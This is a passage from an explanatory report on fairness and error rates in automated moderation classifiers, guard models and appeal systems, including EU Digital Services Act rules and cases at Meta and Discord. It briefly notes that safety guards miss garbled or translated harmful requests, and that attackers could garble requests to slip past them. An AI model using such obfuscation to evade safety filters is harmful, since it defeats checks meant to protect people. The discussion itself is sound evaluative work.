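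Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmful cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

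A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of harmless cases in a group and y the average score of harmful ones. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate b, so b = (1 − b)x + by, or b(1 − y + x) = x. If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must also be the same, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

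Accuracy can also differ between groups whose error rates are identical, which complicates comparisons. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), which covers systems that identify the group a post attacks, gives an example in which accuracy differs because people attack one group less often than the other.

These theorems explain part of Meta's dilemma, since abuse may have been more common in some places, but they don't account for the failures on garbled Russian or translated agent requests. In those tests, researchers gave the guards the same requests in different forms, so the base rates were equal and the extra errors came from the guards.

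### Inferring a person's group

To apply a different threshold to each group, a company must be able to identify the group at the time of each decision. Software can usually identify a post's language from its text, though less reliably when people romanise or mix languages. Dialect, race and first language are harder to identify, and a company would have to ask people for them or guess.

Suppose 5% of harmless messages are in a dialect with a false-positive rate of 9.2%, compared with 1% for other messages. A tool recognises 80% of the dialect messages and mislabels 5% of the others as dialect. More than half of the messages it labels as dialect would be mislabelled, and the false-positive rate for everything labelled as dialect would be 4.7%, about half the dialect's true rate. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) develops methods for correcting disparity measurements made with such noisy labels.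 But correcting an average doesn't help a person whose dialect the tool fails to recognise, and abusers could imitate the dialect to get a higher threshold.

The law can also limit the use of different thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that US courts apply heightened scrutiny when public bodies explicitly base decisions on race or gender. This could affect a state university, but it doesn't bind private platforms. Courts have allowed some uses, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a gender-specific risk tool because it was more accurate. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions has since made explicit use of race riskier. But US employment and housing law can also prohibit a policy that ignores group membership if it causes an unjustified disparity. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of data that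 reveal ethnic origin.

For most deployers, a threshold based on the language or quality of the input is more practical than one based on the person. They can still use volunteers' stated backgrounds to measure errors without using anyone's background to make decisions.

### A cap on false positives

A cap on the false positive rate, such as the one Jabarian and Imas recommend for AI-text detectors, is easy to explain, and a deployer can set it using only harmless examples, which are usually plentiful. But a small group can have a much higher rate even when the overall rate is within the cap, so the cap should apply to each group separately. A cap also doesn't limit misses. In the dialect example, a cap of 1% leaves 63% of abuse undetected.

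Classifiers with similar overall scores can catch very different shares of harmful cases under a strict cap on false positives. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared LeanGuard, a guard with 0.4 billion parameters that gives an immediate verdict, with GuardReasoner-1B, a larger guard that first writes out its reasoning. Their average F1 scores on public tests were about 83 and 82. With false positives capped at 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%.

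Na attributes the difference to GuardReasoner's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1. If 3% of harmless requests score as high as the most obviously harmful ones, an operator can't reach a 1% false-positive rate without letting many harmful requests through. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) likewise found that reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing detection at strict false-positive rates.

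Na built LeanGuard, and another way of extracting a score from GuardReasoner might narrow the gap between the two. Na also leaves multilingual tests to future work. The result is still a good reason to compare guards at the false-positive rate a deployer intends to use. Even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Review, milder actions and abstention

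A platform that removes some posts automatically and sends less certain ones to reviewers can set both thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each action. Suppose that wrongly removing a post is a loss of 10 units, leaving a harmful one up is a loss of 20, and having a person check it is a loss of 1. If reviewers are always right, checking has the lowest expected loss for posts with a probability of harm between 5% and 90%. Without reviewers, the platform would remove every post with a probability above 33%.

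If reviewers misjudge a fifth of the posts, perhaps because they don't know the dialect, the range where review is worthwhile shrinks to between 17% and 58%. A review band therefore works best where a company employs people who understand the language. It can also create long queues for poorly served languages, as Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues' test on Tamil posts suggests. The deployer has to decide whether a post stays visible while it awaits review.

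A milder action, such as a warning screen, reduces the harm of a false positive. If a wrongly placed warning does 1 unit of harm and a correct one prevents half the harm of a bad post, the cost rule puts the threshold at 9%. The system would then put warnings on many more harmless posts than it would otherwise remove. That may be acceptable if posters can see the warning and object, but a hidden penalty such as demotion is harder to justify at such a low threshold.

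A system could return no verdict when it can't read an input, such as the *FaceForensics++* frames in which software found no face. But confidence scores don't reliably identify unreadable inputs. Du and colleagues found that outside English, models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. So a deployer also needs to check other things, for example the language, text length or file compression.

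When a classifier abstains, whoever uses it still needs a default action. A social media company could leave an unreadable comment visible, and a teacher could ignore a missing AI-detection score and look at the student's drafts. A chatbot that receives a garbled question about pathogens could ask the user to rephrase it. Answering such questions by default would give attackers a reason to garble their requests.

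### A test before launch and after each change

A deployer can check most of this with a few thousand examples. It should set the pass marks and the weight given to each type of error before it sees any results, so that nobody adjusts them to fit.

1. Choose the threshold from the costs, and set a maximum false-positive rate and a maximum miss rate for every group.
2. Collect harmful and harmless inputs in each important language and dialect, with harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Ask speakers to write or select them and to label them.
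3. Make degraded copies of the same inputs, for example with typos, Latin letters, repeated compression or a screenshot.
4. Run everything through the whole live system, including language identification and translation. Run some inputs twice to measure random changes.
5. For each group and each kind of degradation, record false positives, misses, abstentions and the share sent to review, as well as AUC.
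6. If AUC is high but the errors are uneven, reset the threshold on half of the examples and check it on the other half. If AUC is low, improve the model or the input, or limit the system to milder actions and human review.

Machine-translated tests can make a system look better than it is. In all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, models scored higher on a language model's translation than on a human translation of the same items. On one reading test, the gap between Tamil and English scores was 15.3 percentage points with human translation and 6.2 with machine translation.

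The pass marks should cover both false positives and missed harmful inputs. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of guard models, highlights low false-positive rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful inputs, because a guard that flags almost nothing will also have a low false-positive rate. For each group, 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples, all independent, are enough to detect most large gaps in error rates. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 1%, a deployer needs about 300 harmless examples with no false positives.

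A test with 200 harmless and 200 harmful examples for each of ten groups has 4,000 inputs. If three people label each input at a minute per label, the work takes 200 hours, which a large platform can easily pay for. The deployer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the threshold, the rules or the translation software. It should also have speakers of the language regularly label a random sample of live inputs, including ones the system did not flag. It should do this more often during a war or an election, when both the base rate and the language can change within days.

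## How people contest a wrong flag

Even a well-chosen threshold flags some harmless posts, and the people who posted them then have to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that made them, which reversed 30%. These figures cover only people who knew about a decision and objected to it, so they are a poor guide to how many wrong flags there are or who receives them.

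### What an appeal has to provide

Suppose TikTok wrongly removes the video that the woman in Chennai captioned in romanised Tamil. To contest the decision, she first needs to know about it. If the company had only demoted the video, she might think that nobody liked it. She also needs a more specific reason than "bullying", because she couldn't learn from that label that the software had mistaken her Tamil for English. If she could see the transcript or translation it used, she could point out the mistake in one sentence.

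The person who reviews her appeal should be able to read romanised Tamil and should see the file she uploaded, not a translation or a compressed copy. Otherwise the review may repeat the error, as happened when Meta let its classifiers decide the appeal over the Al-Shifa video. She also needs a decision by a fixed date, since a video of a local dispute may be worthless after a month. If she wins, TikTok should restore the video and remove any strike from her account. It should also report the error to the classifier's developers, or the classifier may well flag her next caption too.

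### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers many of these needs for online platforms. The table compares them with the text published by the Council of the European Union.

| What the user needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Notice | A message by the time the restriction starts, even for demotion |
| Reasons | The rule or law at issue, the facts behind the decision and any use of automation |
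| A competent reviewer | Supervision by "appropriately qualified staff", with no explicit mention of language |
| The original file | Nothing specific |
| A deadline | "Timely" handling by the platform, and normally 90 days for an outside settlement body |
| Restoration | Reversal "without undue delay" if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| Correction of the classifier | Nothing specific in the rules on complaints |

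Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right, so targets of abuse can contest misses. Small companies must give reasons for their decisions but are exempt from the rules on complaints.

Platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", but Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise at a higher level without reading each complaint. On that reading, software could reject thousands of appeals in Slovak while a manager who can't read Slovak monitors the totals. A better rule would let software grant appeals but leave every refusal to someone who reads the language.

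A user can also take a dispute to a settlement body that a national regulator has certified as independent. This costs the user little or nothing. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and it can't recover its costs from a user who acted in good faith but lost. The body's decision isn't binding, but both sides must engage with the body in good faith.

Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for their automated tools. The largest platforms must break down accuracy and moderation staff by official EU language. The Act does not require any platform to break down complaints or reversals by language, so readers can't tell whether Slovak speakers complain less often than French speakers or lose more often.

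Compliance with the reporting rules is patchy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the eight largest social media platforms' first reports in the EU's standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

### Results at the settlement bodies

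Regulators have certified nine settlement bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible, and the centre took 65 days on average to decide. The table covers the cases in which the centre could examine the content.

| Dispute | Decisions | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
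| Post left up after a report | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | About 2,900 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%, but default decisions do not show whether the platform misjudged the post.

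Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and over 5,000 were eligible. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that led to the suspension. The user often can't supply it either, because it disappeared with the account.

Even when a user wins a dispute, the platform may not change its decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin. TikTok's final decision matched the body's recommendation almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users who complained about TikTok got what they wanted in 69% of cases, and those who complained about Meta in fewer than 7%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in promoting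 the system, but that doesn't explain why TikTok cooperates so much more than Meta.

### Meta's account bans

In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had almost a million followers, for their business teaching English. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the appeal as automated. Meta said in March that AI would take on more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals.

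The Hansons run the business from Portugal, so EU law gave them the right to go to a settlement body or a court despite that message. But Meta would probably not have given a settlement body the content, and the business would have stayed closed in the meantime.

Athenia Rodney, who runs the organisation JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. The classifier may therefore have been right about the content, while Meta punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. She might also have had trouble in the EU, because Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material.

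Meta replied that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But without the staff's error rate, readers can't tell how often the new tools make mistakes, and the tools could still do worse than staff in some languages. Meta's reply doesn't address the complaint that users couldn't reach a person. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

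Users outside the EU depend much more on what a company chooses to offer. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts Canadian press reports about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, and only chatbots answered her. When journalists asked about the case, Meta referred them to a post about its support tools. Without a stated reason, no one outside Meta can judge whether the ban was a mistake.

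Meta's Oversight Board has expressed "due process concerns" about the company's account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

### Discord's bans on cleared accounts

Discord, a chat service, compares uploaded images with known child abuse material. From May 2026, it banned thousands of people who had shared harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. This kind of matching has to tolerate small changes to catch cropped and recompressed copies, which probably makes it easier to confuse images that share a coarse pattern.

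*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that Discord expects some false matches, so its staff are supposed to review each match before the company acts against an account. *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026), an article in Chinese, describes two software faults that defeated this safeguard. One caused an immediate ban when the system should only have paused the user's uploads. The other kept the ban in place after a reviewer had cleared the image. The faults affected about 8,200 accounts by early July and another 200 over a single weekend.

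Discord's reviewers could see the image and correctly clear the user while the account stayed banned. A report based on the reviewers' decisions would have counted these errors as corrected. A daily count of cleared accounts that were still banned would have exposed the fault quickly, but Discord noticed it only after users complained publicly.

The company apologised, admitted it should have found the problem sooner and said it had restored every affected account, though some users on X disputed that. In the meantime, game developers and others who work through Discord had lost access to their contacts, and at least one user said a Minecraft screenshot had led the company to accuse them of posting child abuse material.

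### Equal harm, unequal records

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. In one group, 20% of the people affected appeal, and in the other, 5% do. Half of the appeals succeed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Reversals | 100 | 25 |
| Success rate of appeals | 50% | 50% |

Neither the number of reversals nor the success rate of appeals shows that 900 people in group A and 975 in group B never got their posts back. The number of reversals suggests that group A suffers four times as many errors, while the success rate suggests that the system treats both groups alike. If developers retrain the classifier on reversed decisions, 80% of the corrections will come from group A, so group B may fall further behind. In practice, people whose posts broke the rules appeal too, and their failed appeals lower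 the success rate without changing the number of wrong removals.

Reversals can still prove that a platform has missed its own target. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) treat each reversal as an admitted error if the reviewer used the same evidence and rules as the original decision. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed or why. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes.

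A low number of reversals doesn't prove that the error rate is low. If the platform had removed 10,000 posts from each group in the example, reversals would show error rates of at least 1% in group A and 0.25% in group B. Neither figure would breach a 3% target, even though the true rate is 10% in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders may have nothing to compare the reversals with.

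### Who appeals

The Commission publishes totals, which don't show who appeals, but Appeals Centre Europe ranks countries. More eligible disputes came from Belgium than from Italy, Spain or Germany, each of which has several times its population. Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia had the most disputes relative to population. The Centre's forms are available in only seven languages, which don't include Lithuanian, Greek or Slovak, so having a form in the local language can't be the only factor.

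Organised groups probably explain part of the pattern. The Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up, mostly in Slovak, and the Centre overruled the platform in 84% of those it could review. Together with one Polish and one Belgian organisation, digiQ accounts for more than a third of all the decisions the Centre made after seeing the content. Platforms can seem to serve a community with such an organisation much worse than one without, even if they make the same errors in both.

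Many users may not know that they can go to a settlement body, and the Centre complains that platforms have made no progress in telling them. Others misunderstand what the bodies do. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those rejections because the cases fell outside the Act's rules on settlement. People may also lack time, expect to lose or fear drawing attention to their account. Counts of disputes can't measure how common these reasons are, but a survey of people who accepted a removal without appealing could.

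### Checking a random sample

A company can compare groups fairly by asking speakers of each language to judge a random sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed. In the example with 10,000 removals per group, a sample of 400 from each would contain about 40 wrong removals. The company would estimate an error rate of 10%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, which means between 700 and 1,300 wrong removals in each group. This estimate is less precise than a count of reversals, but it correctly suggests that wrong removals are about equally common in the two groups.

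Finding misses requires a sample of posts that the classifier did not flag. Harmful posts are rare among them, so it helps to check a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold and adjust the estimate accordingly. Suppose 950,000 unflagged posts have low scores and 50,000 score close to the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of each and find one harmful post in the first sample and 30 in the second. The estimate is 950 + 1,500 = 2,450 missed posts. Pooling the samples without adjustment would give 15,500, more than six times as many. The figure of 950 depends on a single harmful post, so the company should check many more low-scoring posts before relying on it.

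Auditors can make the same mistakes as the classifier they check. Agarwal and colleagues note that auditors often use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system. If everyone misreads a dialect in the same way, a larger sample will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Audit teams should therefore include speakers of the dialect from outside the company, and auditors should judge each case before seeing the original decision.

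Measuring errors doesn't necessarily reduce them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review made no appreciable difference to how often a higher court sent cases back.

### Who has to prove what

Rodney had to show that her account was genuine. A student accused of using AI may have to produce drafts or defend an essay aloud, and a biologist may have to verify her institution before an AI company lets her ask dual-use questions. These demands favour people with the right records over, for example, a student who has no drafts because he writes in one sitting, or an independent researcher with no compliance officer to vouch for her.

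Verifying researchers in advance can spare those who are approved many later disputes. But some of its errors are missing from the appeals data, because qualified people who decide not to apply are never refused.

A fairer process would put the burden of proof first on whoever holds the evidence. A platform has the original upload, the classifier's score and any translation, while the user may no longer have any evidence. Appeals Centre Europe applies this principle when it rules in favour of users because the platform hasn't sent it the content, though the platform can ignore the ruling. A university should likewise have evidence beyond a detector's score before it asks a student to prove anything. The case for making the user prove their case first is strongest where a single missed detection could help someone build a weapon, since an appeal can't undo that harm.

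### What appeals cost the platforms

Careful review is expensive. At two minutes each, the 165 million appeals in the EU would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,700 people working full time for two years. At ten minutes each, they would take about 8,600 people over the same period. The largest platforms can afford their share of this work, but they also need reviewers for languages with few appeals and extra staff during a war or an election. The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study sent the EU 630 million statements of reasons in half a year, about 3.4 million a day, which is too many to write by hand.

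Many people who appeal did break the rules. Appeals Centre Europe upheld about two-thirds of the account suspensions it could review, including TikTok's ban on a user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. That share may not apply to all suspensions, since platforms may be more willing to send it the content when their case is strong. Appeals are free, so a spammer can file them in bulk, and a swindler can use detailed reasons to reword the next scam. The Act doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, and it requires them, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones.

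At User Rights, a settlement body, platforms corrected their own decision early in the procedure in 35.8% of completed cases. This suggests that a better first review would have resolved some disputes sooner, before they reached a settlement body. The rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another.

A platform also has to decide what a user may do while an appeal is pending. Restoring a suspected scammer's account could cost other people money, but deleting an innocent person's account can destroy a business or years of photographs. Pausing uploads, as Discord intended, limits both harms if a reviewer decides within a day or two. The platform should keep the account's contents until the appeal deadline has passed.
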